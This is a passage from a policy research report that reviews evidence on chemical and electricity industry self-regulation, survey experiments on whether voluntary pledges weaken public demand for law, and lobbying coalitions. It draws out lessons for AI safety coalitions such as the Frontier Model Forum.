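Companies that join may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. The before-and-after gap remained, but in a separate analysis of the years from 1990, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Only companies that joined or left during those years could affect the second result, and few did. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than non-members, but much less sure that it had slowed them down.

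They also suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would make the programme look like a failure. Researchers would face the same problem if an AI coalition's published tests led outsiders to improve.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection by using instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but have no other effect on the outcome. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less work left to meet the programme's codes, so it is more likely to join, but the pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. Any link between that pressure and pollution in Louisiana should therefore come from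 membership. The method fails if Dow responds to the pressure by installing the same new equipment at both plants.

A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase is equivalent to losing about four years of reductions. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the study covering 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The finding that the programme did not cut members' pollution therefore looks solid, but the finding that it increased their pollution depends more on the sample and the method.

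The same two economists got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. A company therefore has selfish reasons to use a competitor's advice on preventing explosions. If so, an AI coalition should be best at preventing failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a model, and worst at preventing harms to other people.

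### Why weak performers join

A company with a poor record has the most to gain from looking like everyone else. King and Lenox describe membership without enforcement as a "smoke screen" that hides the differences between companies. Membership also offers some protection after an accident, because a company can say it was following accepted practice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership is worth 4 to a dirty company, because regulators and campaigners are watching it, and 2 to a clean one. Meeting the codes would cost the dirty company 6 and the clean one 1. If the association enforces the codes, only the clean company joins. If it doesn't, the dirty company can join, ignore the codes and gain 4, more than the clean company gains by joining.

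Economists call it adverse selection when a voluntary programme attracts weak performers, and moral hazard when members stop trying after joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which weakens each company's reason to make it work. But weak performers may also join because they need help, and a programme that teaches them something is working as intended. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies joined in large numbers after 1990 or that clean ones left in disgust.

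Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, so King and Lenox wanted informed outsiders, such as a regulator or independent certifiers, to enforce it. The industry was already moving in that direction. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it answered their criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

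Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on members' emissions. One possible reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required procedures, and a company can have all of them and still pollute heavily. Illinois's AI law has a similar weakness, because its audits test a developer only against its own safety framework.

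The Frontier Model Forum's admission conditions favour careful companies, so its members were probably more careful than average before they joined. Responsible Care's members started out dirtier than average. A simple comparison with outsiders would therefore tend to make the Forum look more effective than it is and Responsible Care look less effective than it was.

### What chemical companies asked for

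None of these results shows what members wanted from government. One of Responsible Care's ten principles commits companies to help create "responsible laws, regulations and standards", which is compatible with almost any lobbying position. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite the researcher Michael Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. His evidence concerns the association's motives, and individual members may have disagreed.

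Responsible Care also did not stop Congress from strengthening the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the programme's launch. Regulators went on to set technology standards for plants that emit hazardous pollutants. The bill might have been tougher or passed sooner without the programme, but pollution data can't show whether this is true.

A researcher could study members' lobbying by matching the membership lists to federal lobbying disclosures. But the disclosures don't show which side a company took, and companies joined the association partly to have it lobby for them. In the draft's estimates, belonging to the association before Responsible Care existed raised an average plant's chance of being in the programme from 7% to 40%. Nash points out in a chapter published by the US National Academies that companies can also benefit from an association's lobbying without joining. A non-member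 that does no lobbying may be content with what the association is asking for.

### Early and late joiners among electricity companies

The Climate Challenge programme had a clearer political purpose. President Clinton promised in 1993 to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable emission permits. The electricity companies and the Department of Energy then set up a voluntary programme in which each company chose its own target. Companies faced no penalties for missing their targets and could leave at any time. The department wrote on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

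Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 electricity companies. Sixty-two joined a voluntary agreement at a ceremony in March 1995 after helping to negotiate its terms, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Because the companies chose whether and when to join, the researchers first estimated how likely each was to join early, join late or stay out, then used those estimates to explain its emissions.

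Early joiners were under more political pressure. Their states' members of Congress voted for environmental measures more often, and the companies spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the industry's trade association, to be among the largest sellers in their state and to have already invested in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in these controls than early joiners, or even than companies that stayed out.

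The early joiners cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by more than non-participants did, but the late joiners did not, and the programme as a whole made no significant difference. By October 1996 the Department of Energy had announced that participants had pledged nearly half of all the cuts the United States had promised, so later joiners could share the credit without doing much. Staying out had also become embarrassing: a campaign group had put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters partly because it had not joined. The contrast between early and late joiners is less certain than the overall result because there were only 21 late joiners.

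The companies that made the most real effort also had the closest ties to an association that was fighting regulation. Its president said in 1996 that the industry would continue its voluntary programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". A legislator who assumed that a company with falling emissions would welcome a law might well have been wrong. Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not measure what each company lobbied for, and some may have been preparing for a law while their association opposed one. The department had suggested that early cuts might earn credit against future compulsory limits, which gave companies a reason to join even if they expected the programme to fail politically.

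They also describe a German agreement that was more explicit about what industry would get in return. In 1995 the main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. This is unusually direct evidence of a voluntary programme delaying a law, though only until 1999, when Germany began taxing electricity after a change of government.

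### When a company lobbies for a costly law

By 2009, some American electricity companies supported a national cap on emissions. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) explains such support as a way for companies to raise their rivals' costs.

In her model, a company gains from a law that raises both its own and its rival's costs only if the rival's costs rise by more than twice as much. Two companies sell the same product, and each offers campaign contributions to a policymaker before deciding how much to produce. Suppose a law adds 1 to the first company's cost per unit and 3 to its rival's. The rival produces less, the price rises by about 1.33, and the first company earns about 0.33 more on every unit. If the rival's cost had risen by only 1.5, the price would have risen by about 0.83 and the first company would have lost about 0.17 per unit.

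To test the argument, Kennard collected data on companies that lobbied for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which passed the House but not the Senate. She estimated each company's likely costs from its location, since a factory's electricity bill would rise more in a coal-burning state. Companies whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill. Investors also expected uneven effects. After the House vote, manufacturers' shares did worse than predicted on average, but in many industries a minority did better.

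In the aluminium industry, for example, Alcoa supported the bill and got most of the power for its smelters from hydroelectric dams. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter bought power from a company that burned mostly coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. Alcoa was also a founding member of the US Climate Action Partnership, the coalition that asked Congress for a cap. A study that compared only members with non-members might attribute Alcoa's lobbying to the coalition, even though Alcoa's cheap, clean power could explain both its lobbying and its membership.

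Companies sometimes discover this advantage only after a law passes. In 2004, Colorado voters approved a renewable energy requirement that Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity company, had opposed. Xcel met the requirement easily while its competitors' older gas plants struggled, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. The first law led Xcel to change its position, with no safety coalition involved. In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue that most research treats companies' positions as fixed, although they can move from opposition to support over several rounds of lawmaking.

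### Studies that measure commitments and lobbying together

Few researchers have studied companies' voluntary commitments and lobbying in the same dataset. Favotto and Kollman noted this gap in *Mixing business with politics*, which examined how 150 corporations coordinate the two. In *Responsible Lobbyists?*, Favotto, Kollman and McMillan (2023) then compared large companies' testimony to UK parliamentary committees. Companies with strong social responsibility commitments were more likely than others to discuss and support specific policy measures, and they gave fuller reasons.

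This result best supports the hope that voluntary commitments and support for law go together. But a specific measure need not be a binding rule, and the commitments were the companies' own, not a coalition's. The comparison also can't show whether making commitments changed a company's lobbying or whether the same managers favoured both.

Van den Broek's *Soft Law Engagements and Hard Law Preferences* (2021) is the closest match to the question about coalitions. It compares the EU lobbying positions of companies that signed the UN Global Compact, a set of voluntary principles, with those of other types of interest group. A difference between a signatory company and a charity could easily come from the type of organisation rather than from signing.

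The table separates what each study measured.

| Study | Conduct | Lobbying | Whether a law passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Members improved no faster | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Members polluted more | Not measured | Not measured |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Members had fewer accidents | Not measured | Not measured |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Certification made no detectable difference | Not measured | Not measured |
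| Delmas and Montes-Sancho | Only early joiners cut emissions more | Association opposed mandates; companies not measured | Not measured |
| Kennard | Not measured | More support where rivals faced high costs | One bill, which failed |
| Favotto and colleagues | Commitments only | More support for specific measures | Not measured |

### What carries over to AI

These methods mostly can't be used to study AI safety coalitions. The chemical studies needed data from thousands of plants, and the Frontier Model Forum has six members. In a footnote to their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also warn that almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves few non-members to compare members with.

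Their estimates imply about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme and 1.3 with it. At those rates, six plants would have an accident roughly every four years without the programme and every 13 years with it. With only six plants, even an effect that large would take decades to detect, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

AI also has no equivalent of the toxic release inventory. King and Lenox could track the same 246 chemicals for ten years because a law required companies to report them. That binding rule let them find that a voluntary programme was not reducing its members' pollution, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. The incident reports that California and New York now require could make similar studies of AI companies possible, provided the states define incidents consistently. Researchers would have to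 allow for careful companies finding and reporting more of their own failures, a problem King and Lenox also raised about the chemical data.

The pattern of early and late joiners may also hold for the Forum, though the evidence is slight. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the Forum was announced. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments, the two scored about ten percentage points lower than the four founders, but they had also been members for a much shorter time. The founders' better scores don't show that they agree about law, just as the electricity companies' emission cuts didn't show that they wanted a cap.

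Kennard's argument is the most useful for predicting what AI companies will lobby for, because it depends on their costs rather than on which programmes they have joined. It may apply more easily to six companies than to two. In her model, if six companies sold the same product, one would gain from a law that raised the other five's costs, on average, by just over 20% more than it raised its own. A developer that already pays outside evaluators and releases its products more slowly could plausibly be in that position.

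However, her model concerns costs that rise with every unit sold. Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety law, such as the price of an audit, would be fixed, and a fixed cost doesn't raise the market price unless it drives a competitor out. A rule that delayed releases could matter far more, because a company may take customers from a competitor that has to wait. Companies' positions on waiting periods should therefore reveal more about their competitive interests than their positions on audits do.

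## Experiments on whether voluntary programmes weaken demand for law

A voluntary programme can forestall a law only if it makes voters, campaigners or officials less keen to have one. Case histories and pollution data can't isolate this effect, because companies choose when to act and legislators have many reasons for not passing a bill. In an experiment, researchers can isolate it by describing the programme to some people, chosen at random, but not to others, and asking everyone whether they want a law. Because the groups are assigned at random, a large enough gap between their answers must come from the description.

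### Voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes forestall regulation. They studied voters, activists and government officials, and the conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists. Even relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

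The results for activists and officials matter more than the result for voters, because activists pay for the campaigns that produce bills and officials help draft them, while most voters never ask for a particular bill. If a modest programme satisfies even committed activists, companies may be able to prevent a campaign cheaply, as they try to do in Maxwell and colleagues' model.

Voluntary programmes weakened demand for law most when every company in an industry joined. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, describes this as a difference between depth (how much companies promise) and breadth (how many companies promise it). An industry that wants to weaken demand for regulation while promising as little as possible would therefore do best with a shallow commitment that every company joins.

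No joint effort in AI is that broad yet. xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord. If the environmental result carries over, these gaps make both efforts less effective at forestalling a law. Members who lose business to outsiders may also come to want a law, so a coalition that hoped to avoid one would have good reason to recruit the outsiders.

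### Swiss voters and a real referendum

Swiss campaigners proposed the Responsible Business Initiative, a law that would have made companies liable in Swiss courts for environmental damage and human rights abuses abroad. Before the country voted on it, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer tested whether voluntary action by companies would reduce support for state intervention. Their paper, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), reports a nationally representative experiment with 1,564 people. About 60% favoured state intervention at first. Self-regulation by companies lowered that figure, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

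*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019), an earlier account of the Swiss team's work, reports that 60% of those surveyed in November 2018 said they would vote for the initiative. If companies took strong voluntary measures, the predicted share fell by five to ten percentage points, to between 50% and 55%. At least half would therefore still support the law.

But that is enough to change the result of a close vote. In November 2020 the initiative won 50.7% of the vote but failed because it did not carry a majority of cantons, and a milder government proposal took its place (Engineering News, *Swiss firms narrowly avoid 'Responsible Business' liability as vote divides nation*). Voluntary programmes may have had little to do with the drop in support from 60%. *The attitude of the Swiss population to the issue of corporate responsibility* (NRP 73, 2019) reports that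 support in the 2018 survey also fell when people read arguments against the initiative. Voters had two years to hear such arguments before the vote.

The Swiss finding that credibility matters is compatible with the American finding that modest programmes are enough, because how much a company promises is separate from whether people believe it. For AI companies, outside audits are the obvious way to gain credibility. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' own assessments, and even to direct government testing. It also cites research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible. So the external auditors that the White House accord requires could make companies safer and also weaken the demand for a law.

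### Whether exposing weak promises restores demand

Kolcava's explanation for these results is that people's demand for regulation depends on how much they think companies are already doing. The more companies seem to be doing, the less good people expect a new law to do, because less seems left to achieve. People also expect further improvements to cost more, because the easy ones seem to be finished. Both expectations reduce public demand for more regulation.

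If that is right, people who learn that a voluntary programme achieves little should want more regulation. Kolcava tested this in late 2019 on 2,112 Swiss voters, in an experiment about plastic waste from shops and carbon emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the companies' voluntary measures. A third read about the measures and then read an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental record.

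People who read the accusation rated the companies' voluntary measures as less effective than the neutral group did, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Yet across the two industries, they were not significantly more supportive of either a duty to report or strict legal limits. The closest to an exception was a reporting duty for car importers, for which support was 0.24 points higher than in the neutral group and 0.27 points higher than among people who had read only about the voluntary measures. These figures imply that reading about the measures alone had lowered support by just 0.03 points, so there was almost no lost support to restore.

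Kolcava suggests that people who have heard a long public debate may already have firm views. Opinions on frontier AI are newer and could change more easily, although the incidents of 2026 may have made them firmer. The Swiss result still gives reason to doubt that a broken AI pledge would by itself produce public demand for law.

People on the left became less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary measures, while those on the right became slightly more supportive, though the change on the right was small enough to be due to chance. Kolcava tentatively suggests that people on the right saw a law as a minimum standard that followed what companies already did.

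Other researchers have found more direct evidence that voluntary action can increase demand for law. In two studies, companies' announcements of changes to their practices could raise public support for legislation requiring the same practices, though the effects depended on people's politics. A company that acts on a problem may convince people that the problem is real. For example, an AI developer that publicises its tests for biological weapons risks tells voters that its models might help someone build such a weapon.

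These results may conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues found less demand for rules much stricter than the voluntary programme, while the announcements raised support for rules that copied what companies had done. A safety coalition might therefore improve the chances of a law that makes its standards compulsory and reduce the chances of one that goes well beyond them. This is consistent with the state AI laws passed so far, which mostly require what leading developers were already doing. This explanation is only a conjecture, since the studies differed in many other ways.

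### A mild measure and a carbon tax

Three behavioural scientists published six experiments in 2019 on whether a mild policy reduces support for a strong one. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a "nudge" that would have electricity companies put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Both would be government policies, so the experiments did not test voluntary action by companies. But the nudge, like a pledge, offers progress at little apparent cost.

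In an experiment with 201 people, 70% chose the tax when it was the only policy on offer. When the nudge was also on offer, 55% chose the tax, although people could choose both. With so few people, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points. A repeat with about 400 people found a smaller fall, from 72% to 63%, which was not quite statistically significant.

The researchers then checked whether people simply disliked choosing two policies at once. The energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but a nudge about pension saving left it at 44%, so people gave up the tax only when the alternative addressed the same problem.

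The order of the decisions also mattered. In another experiment, 61% supported the tax if they decided on it first, but only 43% did if they had already decided on the nudge. Support for the nudge stayed at about 86% even when people considered the tax first. AI companies and the White House agreed on voluntary steps before Congress had voted on a comparable law. If people react in the same way to AI policy, that order is less favourable to the law.

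Policy expertise did little to reduce the effect. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy, support for the tax was 76% when the tax came first and 59% when the nudge came first. The effect also appeared when the researchers analysed only the graduates with policymaking experience.

Either of two explanations removed the effect. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Support was 72% if the researchers explained that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and 73% if they explained that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Neither explanation made people significantly less favourable to the nudge.

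So a legislator can praise a voluntary programme without losing support for a law, provided she also explains how much of the problem the programme does not solve. For the White House accord, she could point out that no public authority can stop a company from releasing a model its auditor has criticised. That may persuade more people than accusing the companies of bad faith, since the greenwashing article did little to increase support for regulation in Switzerland. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because the carbon-tax researchers corrected a belief about a policy, while Kolcava attacked companies' honesty.

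The effect might also be weaker for AI laws because people expect to pay a carbon tax themselves, while an AI developer would bear the direct cost of an audit, so voters have less reason to prefer a painless alternative. The experiments give mixed evidence on this. Stressing the tax's effect on household bills made the tax much less popular, but the nudge then reduced support by about 8 points, much the same as before. Opponents of AI rules also tell voters that the rules would make them lose useful products or fall behind China.

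### From survey answers to lobbying

All these experiments measured people's opinions soon after they read a short description. The carbon-tax surveys of the general public took about five minutes and paid 50 cents. The effect of one reading may fade within days. In a real dispute, people hear about a pledge many times, along with criticism of it, and the repetition could make the effect larger.

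Campaigning takes more time and money than answering a survey, so someone who tells a researcher that she is less keen on a law might never have campaigned for it. Officials have to consider party leaders and donors as well as their own judgement. A ten-point fall in survey support therefore can't be converted into a fall in the chance that a bill passes.

The experimenters also did not measure what companies then asked for. If the public loses interest in a law, a company that opposes it can stop lobbying, but a company that wants the law to bind its competitors has to lobby harder because it can no longer count on public pressure. The experiments support one step in the forestalling argument, that voluntary action can reduce demand for strict rules. But a coalition could have that effect even while some of its members were sincerely asking for a law.

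### The missing experiment on AI

No experiment found so far tests whether AI companies' pledges, audits or shared standards change support for a binding rule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes an experiment with a similar design. Participants imagined working for a company whose AI model had feelings, and some learned that the company had safeguards against the model's suffering. The researchers asked whether participants supported the company's project but didn't ask whether they wanted a law.

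The closest evidence on AI regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked at national or international level. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare.

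People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but government authority to company authority by only about 3. The preference for government was clear in the United States, Britain, Germany and China. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. If the two preferences simply add together, a self-regulation scheme that promised safety would be more popular than a government scheme that promised innovation, which is somewhat encouraging for industry. But people who trusted technology companies were not significantly less likely to want AI regulated, which casts doubt on the idea that companies can forestall a law just by earning trust.

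Lundgren and Tallberg asked people which arrangement they would choose from scratch. Forestalling depends on whether people who already know about a pledge still want a law. To find out, researchers could show everyone the same summary of a bill, preceded by one of five texts chosen at random:

- a neutral account of how bills become law;
- a report that half of the large AI developers have promised to hire outside auditors;
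- a report that all of them have promised this, to test whether breadth matters;
- the same report, adding that independent auditors have confirmed the companies are keeping the promise, to test credibility;
- the report of a promise by all developers, adding that they want Congress to make it compulsory.

The last text matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have made pledges and asked for laws at the same time. If a company's request for a law cancels the effect of its pledge, the pledge threatens legislation much less.

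Half of the participants should judge a bill that only makes the audits compulsory, and the other half a bill that also lets a public authority block a release. This would test the conjecture that voluntary programmes help laws that copy them and harm stricter ones. Five texts and two bills would make ten groups. Each group would need about 390 people, or 3,900 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%. Detecting a fall to 55% would require about 15,300 people in total, slightly more than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

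Opinions are only part of the answer, so the researchers could also offer to send each participant's view to their representative and count how many participants accept. If a safety coalition cooperated, they could also send a briefing on its work to a random half of state legislators' offices, then compare how many legislators in each half sponsored or voted for AI bills over the following year.

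## Resources and membership diversity in coalitions that lobby

So far, AI developers have lobbied separately from their safety coalition. Coalitions that lobby as a group are common in other fields, and researchers have studied hundreds of them, mostly alliances of charities, service providers and business groups. The studies cover whether a coalition lobbies, whether it wins, and what it asks for. A coalition can lobby and win without ever asking for a binding rule.

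### When collaboration turns into advocacy

The networks that coordinate services for homeless people in the United States are one of the closest parallels to the Frontier Model Forum. Since 1994, the federal housing department has required service providers in each area to apply for its money together. The resulting networks, called Continuums of Care, must prepare the application and plan and oversee services, but advocacy is optional. Like an AI safety coalition, each network exists for a purpose other than advocacy and may or may not press for policy changes.

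For *How Structural Variations in Collaborative Governance Networks Influence Advocacy Involvement and Outcomes*, Mosley and Jarpe surveyed all 418 active networks in 2014, and 312 replied. They asked how often each network took part in nine kinds of advocacy, such as meeting legislators, testifying, serving on government committees, publishing policy reports and holding demonstrations. They then added up each network's answers to get a score. The average score was 13.7 and the highest was 30, so most networks advocated only a little.

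Mosley and Jarpe then used data on 263 networks to estimate how the score varied with a network's features. Each figure below compares networks that were alike in the other features.

| Feature | Share of networks with it | Difference in advocacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for advocacy, other than the director | 29% | +3.1 |
| Advocacy committee | 26% | +2.9 |
| Planning several years ahead | 22% | +1.8 |
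| Mainly rural area | 25% | −1.5 |
| Full-time director | 35% | +0.5 (could be chance) |
| Independent nonprofit structure | 25% | −0.3 (could be chance) |

By these estimates, a network with the first three features would score nearly 8 points higher than a similar network with none of them, a difference of more than half the average score.

Networks with larger federal grants also advocated more. The grants ranged from $20,000 to $113 million, so Mosley and Jarpe used their logarithms. If these were natural logarithms, as is usual, a grant ten times larger was associated with about 1.7 more points on advocacy, little more than half the difference associated with a single advocacy employee.

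The survey can't show that hiring an advocate causes a network to engage in advocacy, because a network that already wants to influence policy has a reason to hire one. Together, the features explained only about 23% of the variation in scores. These figures come from the study's manuscript. The abstract of the article published in 2019 also reports that networks with more capacity advocated more.

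The Frontier Model Forum would score above zero on this scale because it has appeared before a House subcommittee, sent comments to federal bodies and published reports. But the scale measures how often an organization advocates, not what it advocates for. A network would get the same score for testifying ten times for a larger grant as for testifying ten times for a new law.

The Forum also shows why money alone is a poor predictor of advocacy. Its members include some of the richest companies in the world and could easily pay for a joint lobbying team, but they have given it no mandate to lobby. If the homelessness networks are a guide, an early sign of change would be the Forum assigning someone to lobby, or a committee starting to agree positions on bills. Outsiders could learn of a new lobbying role fairly quickly, because US law requires organisations that lobby more than a small amount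 to register.

### Who controls the advocacy

A quarter of the homelessness networks were independent nonprofits that existed mainly to run the network. The rest were collaborations without a separate organisation, networks run mostly by government, or networks with no formal structure. The independent networks advocated about as often as the others, but their members had less say in that advocacy.

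Mosley and Jarpe asked each network's lead contact how active the service providers were in the network's advocacy and how much influence they had over it. In 88 networks the providers were both active and influential, and in 99 they were neither. The odds of being in the first group rather than the second were about two-thirds lower for independent networks. Mosley and Jarpe suggest that when a network has its own staff, members become less involved in its daily work, including advocacy.

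This finding is less secure than the one about advocacy staff. The lead contacts rated the providers' influence, and the providers might have rated it differently. The statistical model also explained only about 7% of the differences between networks, so other causes must matter more.

Networks whose member providers were both active and influential reported stronger relationships with state and local decision-makers, by about 0.6 points on a scale where the average was 4.4. But each network's lead contact rated both the providers' role and the relationships, so an optimistic contact would have raised both scores.

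A homelessness network is supposed to carry its members' experience to government, so it is weaker when members lose influence over it. An AI safety coalition could benefit from that loss, because staff who did not need every member's approval to take positions would be freer to ask for duties that some members dislike. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could have that freedom if outsiders held most of its board seats. However, it would still depend on money from the companies, which could leave if it lobbied against them.

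### Coalitions that set out to campaign

Honeycutt and Strong (2012), in *Using Social Network Analysis to Predict Early Collaboration Within Health Advocacy Coalitions*, studied consumer groups that had already agreed to advocate. In 2008 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, began paying coalitions in 12 states to campaign for wider health insurance. It funded one lead organisation in each state and required it to find partners, according to Strong, Honeycutt and Wooldridge (2011), in *Consumer Voices for Coverage*. This left open which partners would start working together soonest.

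Social network analysis suits this question because it records the relationships between each pair of organisations as well as the features of each one. Researchers can then see, for example, whether two groups that often talk to each other also campaign together. Honeycutt and Strong found that every kind of relationship they examined was associated with early joint advocacy, and that communication was most closely linked to the differences between coalitions. Organisations collaborated more if they had more recent contacts with policymakers or had received the grant directly. Even groups with no history of working together could start collaborating early.

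Groups that campaign together have to communicate, so the campaigning may explain the communication. More communication among AI companies therefore might not lead them to lobby together. The foundation was also paying these groups to advocate, while nobody pays the Forum's members to seek a law.

Organisations can cooperate easily without sharing goals. Honeycutt, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Leadership Team Member Organizations and Coalition Structures*, surveyed the same coalitions in their first year, and 98 of 132 organisations responded. In the typical coalition, members rated their willingness to collaborate at 4.2 out of 5. But only about 17% of the main objectives they named for their coalition, weighted by importance, concerned covering all residents, and in two states nobody named such an objective. The coalitions were only months old, so the disagreement may have faded later.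 The Forum's members, however, still disagree about regulation after three years of working together.

Members of these campaigning coalitions also valued staying well informed more than access to important policymakers. The typical coalition scored the first at 3.5 and the second at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. A company that joined the Forum mainly for its technical information would therefore not be so different from these groups, and joining for that reason would not rule out joint lobbying later.

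Strong and colleagues report that the coalitions made significant gains in fundraising, campaigning and several other abilities over the three years of the grant. Most of the state policymakers interviewed thought consumers had become more involved and effective. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the grant money, because the foundation had chosen 12 strong applicants from 40, and Congress passed a major health reform in 2010, which would have drawn consumer groups into the debate anyway. The evaluation could have dealt with both problems better by following some of the 28 rejected applicants.

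Trust can also help a coalition to campaign. *Tobacco Control and Health Advocacy in the European Union* describes an alliance for smoke-free policies whose members told interviewers that years of lobbying together had built trust between them, and that sharing information had been vital to their success. However, they had been lobbying for shared aims, whereas engineers who exchange test results may learn to trust each other's data without their employers agreeing on a bill.

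Organisations also choose their allies, so selection affects these studies as it does the studies of voluntary programmes. The consultancy ORS Impact (2025) reviewed research on how advocacy coalitions form. It cites evidence that shared beliefs bring groups together largely because groups avoid their ideological opponents, and it found that coalitions tend to grow out of existing ties. If AI companies formed a lobbying coalition, its members would probably have wanted similar laws before they joined.

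### Whether a mixed coalition wins

Dodyk writes in *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions* that most lobbyists consider coalitions a critical tool. But early studies found that lobbying in a coalition made no difference to success or was even associated with failure. Later researchers asked which coalitions succeed, and several found that membership diversity matters. When groups that usually disagree back the same bill, a legislator learns that it has wide support and that fewer people are likely to attack her for voting for it.

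In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) tested this idea on 4,757 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die because a committee never takes them up, so he examined which ones a committee amended or sent to the full chamber. He measured diversity by counting the industries and causes among a bill's supporters and subtracting the number among its opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

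Greater diversity among supporters was associated with a better chance of consideration. An increase of about 18 interests, from well below average to well above it, raised the chance by about 9 percentage points. A similar increase in the number of supporting organisations relative to opponents, about 43 more, lowered it by about 11 points. Campaign contributions made no clear difference, even though Lorenz measured them in units equal to the total one political committee would give if it donated the legal maximum to every member of Congress.

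Each new supporter has a small effect. For a bill whose supporters already outnumber its opponents, Lorenz's estimates imply that a supporter from a new industry or cause raises the odds of consideration by about 2%, while another from an industry already on the list lowers them by about 1%. Ten supporters of the first kind would raise the odds by about 23%, and ten of the second kind would lower them by about 12%. These figures account for how each addition also makes the contest larger and more one-sided.

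Lorenz controlled for several factors that could produce a false link, such as the sponsor's party and the total number of groups lobbying on the bill, but he could not rule out all of them. A sensible compromise bill might attract varied supporters and also appeal to a committee chair, who would have taken it up without their support. Groups may also prefer to endorse bills they expect to advance.

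Diversity mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains that few bills can pass then, so committee chairs look more for signs that a bill can win broad support. Under divided government, an AI bill that only developers support may have more trouble getting a hearing than one that hospitals, insurers and unions also support.

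Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were significantly more likely to get what they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less likely to on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that politicians worry more about narrow support when many groups are watching, and that strong competition gives diverse partners a reason to overcome their differences. When few groups are lobbying, the partners still have to work to reach agreement but gain little from it.

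Frontier AI legislation is now a crowded issue, so Junk's results suggest that a mixed coalition would be more effective there than a uniform one. The reverse would be true for an obscure technical standard. The Forum's federal comments on test standards are closer to the second case, so a coalition of similar companies may be quite effective without outside support.

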